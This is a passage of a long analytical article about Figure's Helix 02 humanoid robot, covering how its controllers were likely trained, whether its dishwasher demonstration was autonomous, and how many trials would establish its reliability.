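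On tasks that both designs could attempt, the results were mixed. When the robot had to walk to a table and place a can of cola, the whole-body version made 87% progress and took 12 footsteps on average, while the separate controllers made 67% progress and took 42 footsteps. When it had to move a cup on a shelf, the separate controllers did better, with 93% against 80%. With five attempts per task, neither difference is conclusive. Commanding every joint clearly lets a robot attempt more tasks, but these trials don't show that it makes ordinary grasping more reliable.

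Hu and colleagues also found that their body controller worked best when it received the planned movement 0.2 seconds in advance. A longer preview could make the walk smoother but delayed the robot's response. Figure hasn't said whether System 0 gets such a preview, which processors Helix 02 runs on, or how much time passes between a camera image and the resulting movement.

### Keeping track of the task

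None of the three layers, as Figure describes them, has an obvious place to store what the robot has already done. Carrying the bowls to the counter needs little memory, because each bowl is in the rack, in the robot's hands or on the counter. The full chore needs more, because a half-full rack looks much the same during unloading and loading. Figure says that System 2 puts behaviours in order, but it has not published how Helix 02 keeps track of which stage it has reached.

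The model could take in past images as well as the current one, as the humanoid model described in *WholeBodyWAM* (2026) does. A picture from a minute earlier of the robot taking out a clean plate would show which stage the chore had reached. However, even at one picture a second from a single camera, four minutes of history adds up to 240 images, so a designer would have to discard most of them or compress them.

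Another possibility is that System 2 keeps a summary, as a short text or a set of numbers, and updates it each time it sets a new goal. The summary might record, for instance, that the top rack is empty. This takes far less computing than storing images, but a mistake can persist. If the summary wrongly records the top rack as empty, the robot may leave clean cups there and load used dishes around them.

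A robot may also be able to do much of the chore with hardly any memory. *ω-0* works from the current image, the instruction and the robot's posture, and it predicts how the scene will develop, which gives it some indication of progress. In the kitchen, a pile of used dishes beside a half-full rack would suggest that the robot is still unloading. This works only while such clues are visible and unambiguous.

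Helix 02 may use a simpler mechanism, similar to one in the first Helix. Along with its movements, that earlier model estimated what percentage of the current task was complete. Figure added this output to make learned behaviours easier to string together. With "Carry the bowls to the counter", the estimate would approach 100% as the robot put down the last bowl, and the system could then move to the next instruction on a list. It would only need to remember its position in that list. If a person had written the list in advance, that person, not the model, would have worked out the correct order of the 61 actions.

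Figure doesn't say whether the robot received one broad instruction for the dishwasher run or a series of narrow ones, or who or what supplied them. "No human intervention" means that nobody gave new commands during the run, but someone could have prepared a list beforehand. Figure says the robots in its later bedroom demonstration switched between subtasks "without scripted handoffs", which makes a fixed program less likely there. It also says its living-room demonstration used the same architecture as earlier tasks with new data, so the dishwasher run may have worked similarly.

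Someone could distinguish between some of these possibilities by putting one clean bowl back in the rack while the robot is carrying the last clean dishes to the cupboard. A robot that follows a fixed list would start loading used dishes around the bowl. One that goes by the current scene might take the bowl out again, or it might mistake it for a used bowl it had already loaded. A robot with a record of its own actions would have reason to treat the bowl as out of place, since it had not yet loaded anything.

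## How was the robot trained for the task?

Figure trained Helix 02 separately for movement and for the dishwasher task. System 0 learned to balance and move from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. Systems 1 and 2 learned the task from other data. Figure disclosed almost nothing about that data in January 2026 and a little more in September.

System 0 was trained on 1,000 hours of human motion, recorded as joint movements. It gets no camera images, so it can't tell a plate from a cup or a full rack from an empty one. Even if some of the people in the recordings were washing up, System 0 could have learned from them how to bend over a sink, but not which cupboard the bowls belong in. Press reports have confused this training with the training for the dishwasher task. Tangermann, for example, credited the robot's "dishwasher mastery" to the 1,000 hours of human motion. The mistake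 is understandable, because Figure's announcement says that System 0 enabled all of its results.

### Fitting human motion to a robot

A robot can't directly copy a recording of a person because its limb lengths and joint limits differ from a person's. *Retargeting* converts the recording into movements the robot's body can make. Figure's data are retargeted at joint level, meaning each moment of human movement is converted into a list of angles for the robot's joints.

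The conversion involves compromises. Suppose a person with a 70-centimetre arm reaches for a shelf 65 centimetres away. A robot with a 60-centimetre arm that copied the person's joint angles would stop about 9 centimetres short. To reach the shelf, it would have to lean or take a step, and its posture would no longer match the person's.

Some human movements can't be converted for a robot at all. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a whole-body controller that NVIDIA trained in much the same way as System 0, and gives far more detail than Figure does. The team started with about 700 hours of human motion and retargeted it to the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 motorised joints. They then removed movements that the robot couldn't perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting down, which left 611 hours.

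Very little of NVIDIA's collection resembles housework. Of its 317,189 training clips, 14,513 (under 5%) show people handling props or other objects, while 50,162 show combat, including sword fighting and martial arts. Other clips show people dancing or walking like zombies. These movements are useful for learning balance, since a person who lunges with a sword puts a lot of weight on one foot. Figure calls its own collection large and diverse but hasn't said what is in it.

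### Learning to follow the recordings

A retargeted recording contains positions but no forces. A robot that just moved its joints through the recorded angles would soon fall, because its weight is distributed differently from a person's and its feet land slightly early or late. System 0 therefore had to learn which motor commands reproduce a movement while keeping the robot upright. Figure used *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training makes actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected.

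The idea of rewarding a policy for copying recorded motion became prominent in computer animation. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used it to teach simulated characters, including a humanoid, a dinosaur and a model of the Atlas robot, to do cartwheels and spinning kicks. Earlier controllers that learned from simple goals such as moving forward often developed strange gaits and waved their arms. A recording avoids this by providing a natural pose to aim for at every moment. Because the characters had learned to produce the movement under simulated physics, instead of playing it back, they could also recover from a shove. *DeepMimic* could also add a second reward for a task, such as hitting a target with a ball. Figure mentions only tracking human motion in its account of System 0.

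A tracking reward generally has this form:

*r* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> exp(−*e*<sub>i</sub>²/*σ*<sub>i</sub>²) − penalties

Each *e*<sub>i</sub> is a difference between the robot and the recording, such as the distance between the robot's pelvis and where it should be. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> determines how much that error matters. The reward for each term equals *w*<sub>i</sub> when the match is perfect and falls towards zero as the error grows, at a rate set by the constant *σ*<sub>i</sub>.

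Figure has not published its reward function, but Luo and colleagues have published theirs. One of its terms compares the position of the pelvis with the recording, with *σ* = 30 centimetres and a weight of 0.5. Another compares the head, wrists and ankles, with *σ* = 10 centimetres and a weight of 2. If the pelvis is 10 centimetres off and the other five points are each 5 centimetres off, the two terms add up to

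0.5 × *e*<sup>−0.11</sup> + 2 × *e*<sup>−0.25</sup> ≈ 0.45 + 1.56 ≈ 2.0

out of a possible 2.5. If the five points are 20 centimetres off instead, the second term drops to 0.04 and the total to about 0.5.

A few centimetres of error therefore barely lower the reward, so the policy can depart slightly from the recording to keep its balance. But once a hand is 40 centimetres out of place, bringing it back to 35 hardly changes the reward, so the policy gets almost no guidance. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) therefore ends an attempt when the body's height or tilt, or the height of a hand or foot, strays too far from the recording. The next attempt can begin at any point in the recording, but it begins more often in the one-second stretches where the policy has been failing, because otherwise the policy would spend most of its time practising easy parts, such as the steps before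 a cartwheel.

Both teams discourage movements that would be bad for a physical robot by subtracting reward for jerky commands, pushing joints past their limits, and unwanted contact. With these penalties, Liao and colleagues got a real humanoid to sprint, turn cartwheels and do jumping spins, using the same settings for every movement.

Luo and colleagues then tested in simulation whether one policy could follow almost any movement, using 7,016 clips of kinds of movement that were absent from its training data. A network with 42 million parameters followed 99.6% of the clips without straying too far, and one with 1.2 million followed 98.0%. System 0 has 10 million parameters, between the two, so its small size is no reason to doubt that it can handle a wide range of movements.

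Figure and NVIDIA both prefer tracking because engineers don't have to design a separate reward for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. Luo and colleagues also compared their general policy with another group's controller, built specifically for walking at a commanded speed. In simulation, the general policy stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and the walking controller in 86. However, the walking controller did badly mainly above 2 metres per second, which is much faster than a robot should move while carrying dishes. In a kitchen, the more useful advantage of a tracking policy is that it learns squats, twists and one-legged stances, which a walking controller doesn't.

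### From simulation to the robot

Figure ran more than 200,000 copies of System 0's simulated environment in parallel, so each second of simulated time produced about 55 hours of practice, and falls caused no damage. Figure hasn't said how long the training lasted. For comparison, Luo and colleagues ran 4,096 environments on each of 128 graphics processors for a week, which their published settings suggest was roughly 400 years of simulated practice.

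No simulation matches a real robot exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, or a joint sensor may be slightly out of calibration. *Domain randomization* prepares a policy for such differences by varying the simulated physics, so that the policy can't depend on any one value. Figure describes its randomization as "extensive" but gives no list or ranges. Luo and colleagues varied, among other things, the floor's coefficient of static friction from 0.3 to 1.6, the bounciness of contacts and the starting angles of the joints. They also pushed the simulated robot sideways, forwards and backwards at up to half a metre per second.

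In one of these variations, the team moved the centre of mass of the robot's base by up to 7.5 centimetres forwards or backwards. If the base makes up a third of the robot's weight, that moves the whole body's centre of mass by up to 2.5 centimetres, about as far as a 3-kilogram stack of plates would. A controller could therefore learn to cope with the weight of a stack of plates without training on plates.

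A policy trained with too much randomization tends to move cautiously, because it has to be ready for any floor and any robot body. Liao and colleagues list over-randomization, jitter and poor motion quality among the faults of earlier work. They varied only the floor's friction, the calibration of the joints and the torso's centre of mass, and also applied random pushes.

After training, engineers copy the network to the physical robot. Figure says System 0 transferred directly and worked across its fleet, but it published no measurements. Luo and colleagues tried 124 movements once each on a real G1, and the robot completed 123, compared with all 124 in simulation. The average position error rose from 22 millimetres in simulation to 26 on the real robot, while the error at the feet rose from 29 to 54. If System 0 has a similar weakness, it could matter when the robot has to get its toes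 under the edge of a dishwasher door.

### The 109,504 lines of code

Figure says System 0 replaced code hand-written in C++, a programming language common in robotics. A conventional balance controller usually contains equations for the robot's dynamics, a footstep planner, rules for shifting weight, and exceptions that programmers added after particular falls. System 0 uses a trained network instead. To make the robot crouch differently, an engineer has to change the recordings, the reward or the simulation and retrain the network. Training can produce coordination that would be very hard to program by hand, but nobody can read the network line by line to find out why the robot stepped to the left.

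The line count measures how much code Figure stopped using, but it doesn't show how much better the robot moves. Figure hasn't published the old code or explained what it covered, so the count may include comments and features that were no longer needed. The comparison also omits the software Figure needs for retargeting, simulation and training, and the robot presumably still runs ordinary code for its motors and safety checks. Testing the old controller and System 0 on the same robot and counting the falls would be more informative, but Figure has published no such test.

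### Learning to handle dishes

In January 2026, Figure described the inputs and outputs of Systems 1 and 2, but not how it had trained them to empty a dishwasher. It didn't say how many hours of data or how many demonstrations it had used, or who had recorded the demonstrations or where.

Figure probably used a method similar to the one it used for the first Helix. For that model, it recorded 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour with several robots and operators. It then cut the video from the robots' cameras into segments and asked a vision-language model what instruction would have led to the behaviour in each one. If an operator had made the robot lift a bowl out of a rack and set it down, the vision-language model might have written "Put the bowl on the counter". This let Figure pair language with movement without asking operators to describe everything they did.

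During training, the network predicted a movement from the images and the instruction, and the training software adjusted the network to bring the prediction closer to what the operator had done. This method, called *imitation learning*, involves no trial and error, unlike System 0's training, and gives the network no reward for emptying the rack. The model therefore depends heavily on what operators demonstrated. If no operator ever fumbles a plate, the data contain no example of how to recover. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* reports that the first Helix learned to correct itself after picking up several towels at once by putting back the extras, with no change to the network's design. The recordings probably included operators doing the same.

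Helix 02 also controls the legs, so its training demonstrations probably had to include leg movements. Luo and colleagues built two interfaces for recording this kind of data. In one, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and ankle trackers and holds a controller in each hand, and the robot copies the operator's whole-body movements. In the other, which doesn't use ankle trackers, the operator controls the head, hands, waist height and walking direction, while software generates the leg movements. Figure hasn't said whether it used anything similar.

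Some of the training data may have come from video of people instead of teleoperation. Figure used such video, and no robot demonstrations, to teach the first Helix to navigate. Helix 02 could have learned to walk from the dishwasher to the cupboard in the same way. Video is less useful for learning to grip a wet bowl, because it doesn't record how hard the fingers press.

The NVIDIA experiments are good evidence that balance training doesn't teach chores. Luo and colleagues trained their controller on 611 hours of motion, after which it could follow thousands of kinds of movement. They then put the GR00T model on top of it, and still had to train that model on teleoperated recordings of each task. With 300 recordings, the robot learned to walk to a table and put an apple on a plate, and succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. A longer task, in which it had to pick up a drinks can, walk to a bin,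 open the lid by stepping on a pedal and throw the can in, took 1,000 recordings with several different objects. The robot succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

These numbers don't show how many demonstrations the dishwasher run required. The run was much longer, but many of its steps were alike, so a robot that had learned to put away one bowl had learned most of what it needed to put away the next.

The balance controller can still make a task easier to learn. In the NVIDIA system, GR00T normally sends the controller a compact code that the controller learned during its own training. When Luo and colleagues made GR00T send explicit body poses instead, success on the can task fell from 60% to zero. Helix 02's System 1 sends joint targets, which are neither, so the result doesn't directly apply to Helix 02. But it suggests that how Figure connected System 1 to System 0 could have mattered as much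 as the amount of data.

### What Figure disclosed in September

Figure announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Its comparison with Helix 02 included two facts about the older model's training that the company had left out in January.

Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model. 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, and 华尔街见闻 both report this. The first Helix had also used a pretrained model. Helix 2.5, by contrast, started from random values and did all its pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of human behaviour. Using a pretrained model saves Figure from having to demonstrate every kind of bowl, but the robot must still learn how to pick one up.

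华尔街见闻 reports that Helix 02's task data came from the places where the robot would work, for demonstrations ranging from unloading the dishwasher to 200 hours of autonomous logistics work. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Figure had to collect data at the target site before it could train Helix 02.

The three reports all rely on Figure's announcement, so they count as one source. Figure had a reason to emphasise the old model's limits, since they make the new one look better, but a company is unlikely to invent a weakness in its own best-known demonstration. If the claim that Figure filmed in Adcock's kitchen is also correct, someone had probably collected training data there before the run.

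None of the reports specifies how many hours of data Figure recorded for the dishwasher task, what kind of data it was, or whether the recordings included the dishes used in the demonstration. Teleoperated demonstrations are the most likely kind, given how Figure trained the first Helix. According to 华尔街见闻, Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data as a Helix 02 policy to reach a similar success rate on the same task, but this gives only a ratio, not the amount of data.

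On-site data could have taught the robot details that pretraining couldn't, such as which cupboard holds the cups, how high the shelf is, and where to stand so that the open dishwasher door isn't in the way. The robot had therefore probably learned much of the layout before the run, so its success is limited evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Where did the hip and foot moves come from?

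36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, called the two moves that attracted the most attention the robot's spontaneous choice, but Tangermann saw them as signs of motion-captured training data. Figure says the robot made them because its hands were full, which is compatible with either explanation.

Motion capture can explain how the robot moved but not why it moved at that moment. System 0 may well have learned from recordings of people how to swing a hip or stand on one leg, but it has no input showing the drawer or the dishes still to be put away. System 1 had to request the movement, so the decision must have come from what Systems 1 and 2 had learned.

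System 0's training may not have encouraged contact with the hip. The reward that Luo and colleagues published includes a penalty of 0.1 for each body part, other than the wrists and ankles, that touches something with a force of more than 1 newton. Perfect tracking earns 7, so the penalty wouldn't prevent a useful bump. But if Figure used a similar rule, System 0 would have learned to keep the robot's hips off the furniture unless System 1's targets put them there.

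36Kr is probably right to call the hip movement "spontaneous" if the word means that nobody told the robot to use its hip at that moment, since Figure says the run was autonomous. It is much harder to believe that the robot invented the move. Imitation learning trains a model to match its demonstrations, not to save time, so the model is unlikely to discover a shortcut that no operator used. Reinforcement learning on the whole chore could lead to such a discovery, but Figure describes reinforcement learning only for System 0.

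Operators most likely closed drawers with the robot's hip and raised the door with its foot while recording demonstrations, and System 1 learned to do the same, though neither outlet gives this explanation. Luo and colleagues trained a robot in a comparable skill this way. They recorded 200 teleoperated demonstrations of a robot walking to a bin and stepping on its pedal, and the trained robot then did it in 7 of 10 attempts. It is also possible that operators demonstrated the hip move on only some drawers and the model extended it to others.

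Figure could settle the question with data it already has and a few further trials.

| Test | Expected result if operators demonstrated the moves | Expected result if the robot invented them |
|---|---|---|
| Search the task data for drawers closed with a hip and doors raised with a foot | Many examples | No examples |
| Remove any such examples and train the model again | The moves become rare or disappear | The moves remain |
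| Repeat the chore with the robot's hands empty | It may still use its hip or foot out of habit | It uses its hands, if they are quicker |
| Fill its hands and leave open an oven door, which it has never closed in training | It puts the dishes down first or ignores the door | It tries a foot or a hip |

Searching the training data for the kick would be the simplest test and the hardest to dispute. Knowing the type of teleoperation equipment would also help. If operators couldn't control the robot's feet individually, they couldn't have demonstrated the kick, which would greatly strengthen the case that the robot invented it.

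## What can one video show about autonomy and reliability?

Figure says that the dishwasher run was "fully autonomous, not teleoperated", that the robot worked "entirely from onboard sensors", and that there were "no resets and no human intervention". A viewer can check part of this. A continuous shot of the whole kitchen would show anyone stepping in to straighten a plate or steady the robot. It would also show most resets, since these require someone to touch the robot or the dishes. This check doesn't work where the video cuts or where a person could reach the scene from outside the frame.

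Only Figure's own statements support the other claims. The video would look the same if an operator were controlling the robot from another room, if an employee typed a new instruction whenever the robot paused, or if an extra camera on the ceiling were used to locate the cups.

The robot's movements are only weak evidence of autonomy. Natural walking tells us little, since in NVIDIA's experiments the same balance controller followed commands from both human operators and an autonomous model. The pace is slightly better evidence, since an average of 3.9 seconds per action would be quick for someone steering a whole humanoid remotely. But a practised operator might manage it, and a company can publish that operator's best take.

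Figure is at least unusually explicit about autonomy. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked how robot makers labelled ten of their own videos. Three, all from Figure, were described as autonomous. Five had no statement either way, one had partial labels, and the outlet could not check the last. An explicit claim can still be false, but an employee or a data log could later contradict it. A company avoids that risk by leaving its video unlabelled.

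### Remote operators at Tesla and 1X

On 10 October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at an event in Burbank, California. Employees elsewhere were overseeing many of these interactions, but the robots walked without external control, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg's Ludlow and Welch in the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software.

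Musk did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks, although a video posted online appeared to show a robot bartender saying it was "assisted by a human". Gene Munster, an investor, said afterwards that he had been "fooled". The guests had stood next to the robots, so watching in person is not enough to detect remote control. Viewers can also easily overestimate a partly autonomous robot. Someone who correctly concluded that Optimus was walking by itself could have assumed that it was also pouring the drinks by itself.

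Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, on nearly the same chore as Figure's. Fortune (2025) lists fetching water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher and folding a sweater among its tasks. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025), Stern wrote that NEO nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher and that a person with a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. The operator said in the Journal's video, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

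1X did not hide this arrangement. According to Token Runner, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X had labelled two scenes in its own footage as autonomous, including one of NEO putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that everything the company had marked as AI was fully autonomous. Both accounts can be true, because a company can film chores its robot has mastered, while a reporter picks tasks it may not have learned yet.

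Neither case is evidence that Figure used an operator, but viewers have suspected it of doing so. When Figure livestreamed its robots sorting parcels in May 2026, numerous viewers suggested that people were secretly steering them, according to IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026). TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that one robot touched its head, as an operator might when adjusting a headset. The gesture does not settle whether someone was steering the robot, because a policy that learns from teleoperated demonstrations can also copy an operator's habits.

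TechRadar's reporter also doubted the suspicion, and added that Figure had no reason to lie. But Figure does have a reason, because it needs investors to believe in its robots. The stronger argument for Figure is that everyone who worked on the video would have to stay silent about a false statement this specific, and it would seriously harm the company if anyone spoke up.

### How to rule out an operator

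To rule out remote control, an outside witness would have to control the robot's connections as well as watch the room. The simplest way is to switch off every wireless link before the run and give the witness the emergency stop. If the robot then completes the chore, nobody outside the room could have steered it. If Helix 02 depends on an external computer, the witness could instead record all data passing between that computer and the robot and check it for an operator's commands.

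As a second check, Figure could log everything the robot's cameras and sensors recorded, along with the joint targets that System 1 produced. An auditor would then run the same version of the model on those recordings. If the model had been in control, it should produce nearly the same targets, apart from any deliberate randomness in its calculations. An operator's movements would differ from the model's in many small ways. Figure would have to let the auditor run the model but would not have to publish it.

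Moving objects without warning can reveal whether a robot is replaying recorded motions. If the witness moves a stack of bowls while the robot's back is turned, a robot replaying its motions will reach for the old position. The test would not detect teleoperation, because a remote operator can see the bowls.

Figure tried a version of this test in November 2026. At a summit on 18 November, Musk had said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and that a robot picking up an apple might lose it if someone moved the table. Five days later, Adcock posted a 41-second video of a Figure 03 attempting the task. The robot picked up the apple and put it back, staff moved the table, and the robot walked to the new position and picked up the apple again. 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) points out that such a short video cannot independently verify that the robot was autonomous. Figure also had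 time to rehearse, because Musk had described the test publicly, and its own staff moved the table. The video is good evidence that the robot was not just replaying a fixed motion, but weak evidence about whether it was teleoperated.

According to Modern Robotics & A.I., nobody had independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations as of early December 2026. Figure's account of the dishwasher run is reasonable to believe because it is specific and nothing contradicts it, but no outsider has confirmed it.

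### Sixty-one actions in a row

Even if the run was fully autonomous, the video does not show how often the robot can repeat it. The Decoder objected that Figure had given no data on error rates or on how many attempts the footage took. These numbers matter a great deal in a long task because one unrecovered mistake can spoil all the earlier work.

Suppose that each of the 61 actions succeeds with the same probability *p*, regardless of how the others went. The robot completes the run only if all of them succeed, and the probability of that is

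*P* = *p*<sup>61</sup>

The table applies this formula to several values of *p*. Its last column gives the number of attempts a company would need for at least a 90% chance of filming one complete run.

| Success rate per action | Chance of completing the run | Failed runs in 30 days of daily use | Attempts needed for the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 29 | 52 |
| 98% | 29% | 21 | 7 |
| 99% | 54% | 14 | 3 |
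| 99.8% | 89% | 3 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 2 | 1 |

A robot that gets 99 out of 100 actions right would still leave the chore unfinished almost every other day. To complete 90% of its runs, it would need a *p* of 0.9<sup>1/61</sup>, or about 0.998, which allows one failure in roughly 580 actions. Raising the success rate per action from 95% to 99% takes the robot from hardly ever finishing to finishing about half the time, and raising it to 99.9% might make the robot reliable enough for a household to put up with.

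These rates depend on how Figure counted its actions. If it had divided the same four minutes into 30 larger actions, each would need to succeed only 99.65% of the time for 90% of the runs to succeed, and the household would notice no difference. Per-action success rates from two companies are therefore comparable only if both count actions the same way. The share of completed runs is comparable as long as the chore is the same.

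### How many attempts came before the video?

A company usually publishes its best footage, so a clean video can come from an unreliable robot. If the robot succeeds 10% of the time, 22 attempts give it a slightly more than 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>). If each attempt took four minutes and staff needed ten more to put the dishes back, all 22 would take just over five hours. At a 1% success rate, the same chance would require 230 attempts and about 54 hours, which is tedious but possible for an important product launch.

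How Figure selected the video also affects how much it should change a viewer's opinion. Suppose a viewer thinks Helix 02 completes the chore either 90% or 10% of the time. If Figure made one attempt and promised to publish it whatever happened, a success would be nine times as likely at the higher rate, so it would be substantial evidence for that rate. If Figure kept filming until an attempt succeeded, it would eventually get the same video at either rate. The video would then be almost no help in judging which rate is correct, although the number of attempts would be useful evidence.

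Figure hasn't said which of these is closer to what happened, and there is no evidence that it needed many takes. The nearest thing to a published success rate comes from other chores. According to 爱范儿, the later Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of its trials, and its rate in 30 unfamiliar homes matched the rate Helix 02 had reached at a single site. If the dishwasher run had a similar rate, Figure would have had a 91% chance of filming a complete run within three takes. This is only a rough guide, because the chores were different.

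Even if the video showed the robot's only attempt, one success would be consistent with a wide range of success rates. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on its only attempt, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success supports only the claim that the rate is above 5%.

Counting the 61 successful actions separately does not raise the lower limit on the chance of completing the whole run. If the actions are independent, 61 successes in 61 tries suggest that *p*, the chance that each action succeeds, is above about 0.952. The chance of completing all 61 is then above 0.952<sup>61</sup>, or about 5%, which is the same lower limit that one successful run gives. The actions are also not really separate trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which presents a benchmark for industrial robots, makes this point about jobs that a robot does one after another without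 a reset. Each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind, so counting them as independent understates the uncertainty. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the unit or accounting for the links between jobs.

### Why *p*<sup>61</sup> is only an approximation

The formula assumes that every action is equally hard and that successes and failures do not cluster. Neither is likely in a kitchen.

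A run is less likely to succeed when some actions are harder than others, even if the average success rate per action is the same. Suppose 60 of the actions never fail, but the robot manages to lift the dishwasher door with its foot only 39% of the time. The average is still 99%, yet the robot completes 39% of its runs instead of the 54% it would complete if every action succeeded 99% of the time. Considering the actions separately is more useful to a developer, because fixing that one action would fix the whole chore.

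Clustering can work in the other direction. A robot's cameras might be well calibrated on half of all days, when each action succeeds 99.9% of the time, and slightly off on the other half, when the rate is 98.1%. The average is again 99%, but the robot completes 94% of its runs on good days and 31% on bad ones. Its overall rate is about 63% because many of the failures occur in runs that would have failed anyway. A company that films on a good day can also get several clean takes in a row and overestimate its robot without meaning to.

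Recovery from errors changes the result far more than either effect. In the formula, an action fails only if the robot never puts it right. If the first try works with probability *a*, and the robot recovers from a share *r* of its failures, then

*p* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

If each step succeeds on the first try 95% of the time and the robot never recovers from a failure, it finishes 4% of its runs. If it recovers from nine out of ten failures, the success rate per step, *p*, rises to 99.5% and the robot finishes 74%. To finish 90%, it would have to recover from about 96.5% of its failures. A robot that fumbles regularly can therefore still be reliable if it detects its failures and tries again.

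Figure refers to "implicit error recovery." If Helix 02 recovers well, 61 successful actions in a row don't necessarily mean that it rarely makes mistakes. How often it recovers also depends on the kind of mistake, since the robot can regrip a plate that has turned in its fingers but can't repair a broken glass.

### How small errors compound

In learned behaviour, an error too small to count as a failure can also make the next error more likely, which *p*<sup>61</sup> does not account for. If the robot stops a few centimetres too far to the left, its cameras show the rack from an angle that was rare in training. It may then leave a plate leaning across two slots, with no room for the next plate. By this point the scene may look unlike anything the robot's operators demonstrated.

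In 2010, the researchers Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for a policy that learns by copying an expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarises their result. Let *H* be the number of steps in the task and *ε* the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's at any step. Then, up to a constant factor, the policy falls short of the expert by at most

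min{*H*, *εH*²}

The square appears because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps to go wrong afterward. The probability that the first error comes at step *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. If the policy gets every step wrong from then on, it makes *H* − *t* + 1 errors, counting the first.

If a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from an error, it fails about 16 steps of a 61-step task on average. If each error spoiled only its own step, the average would be 0.6 steps. Doubling the task to 122 steps raises the average for the policy that never recovers to 52, more than triple. A robot that can load one rack reliably may therefore do much worse on the full chore, even though most of the movements are the same.

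The result is a worst case and shouldn't be applied too literally to Helix 02. If each of the 48,000 sets of joint targets in the run counts as a step, the formula gives a useful limit only for error rates below one in 48,000. Real robots can work with far higher error rates, because later targets usually correct small errors. Compounding becomes serious when errors take the robot into situations it hasn't been trained to recover from.

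Correction data can teach a robot to recover from some of its mistakes. Developers can let the trained robot work until it goes wrong, have an operator show how to continue from there, and add the recording to the training data. The next version of the policy is then trained on examples such as a plate leaning across two slots and the movement that fixes it. In DAgger, a well-known method of this type, an expert specifies what to do in the situations that the learner itself reaches.

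This isn't guaranteed to work for every task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, methods that can query an expert do no better than plain copying. The proof uses a task constructed to make the learner's errors compound. Mistakes in a kitchen are usually easier to correct, since a robot can take out a badly placed plate and try again.

Figure had used corrections before. For its parcel-sorting work in early 2025, it removed slow, missed and failed demonstrations from the training data, but kept those in which an operator corrected a problem caused by chance rather than by the operator's own mistake. A model trained on the selected data handled parcels 40% faster than one trained on the full set, with a third less data. The experiment tested the whole selection, so it does not show how much the corrections contributed. Figure has not said whether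 it selected the dishwasher data in the same way.

### How many runs would be enough?

Figure could support a success rate above 90% by showing 29 successes in 29 independent attempts. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 4.7% chance (0.9<sup>29</sup>) of succeeding in all 29, and a less reliable robot has a smaller chance. More generally, *n* successes in *n* independent attempts support a success rate above 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> with 95% confidence.

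| Result | Supports a success rate above | Robot working time at four minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 4 minutes |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 40 minutes |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 3 hours 56 minutes |

Published limits can be slightly lower because many researchers report a two-sided interval, which also allows for error in the other direction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a different approximation and gives an interval of 72% to 100% for 10 successes in 10 trials. By the survey's stricter standard, Figure would need 36 successes in a row to support a success rate above 90%.

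The number of attempts has to be fixed beforehand, because any robot with some chance of success would eventually succeed 29 times in a row if Figure could keep trying. Every attempt must also count, including those that staff abandon. According to Token Runner, Figure's rule for its later home tests was that an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

A perfect streak is a harsh test, though. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would pass only 23% of the time, and even one with a rate of 99% would fail a quarter of the time. A longer test can allow for mistakes. For example, 45 successes in 46 attempts also support a rate above 90%. For estimating the rate itself, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot-hand research, recommends about 100 real attempts, which give a margin of error of at most ten percentage points. The dishwasher task would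 require nearly seven hours of robot time for that many attempts.

The attempts should vary. *Physical AI* warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot ran continuously. Twenty-nine runs on one afternoon, with the same dishes in the same slots, would mainly show that the robot can handle that arrangement on that afternoon. For claims about objects a robot has never seen, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting the objects rather than the attempts, so loading one new bowl 100 times would count as one object.

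Comparing two models takes far more work. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. To show an improvement of that size between two versions of Helix on the dishwasher chore, Figure would need to run each version for almost 24 hours, plus time for resets.

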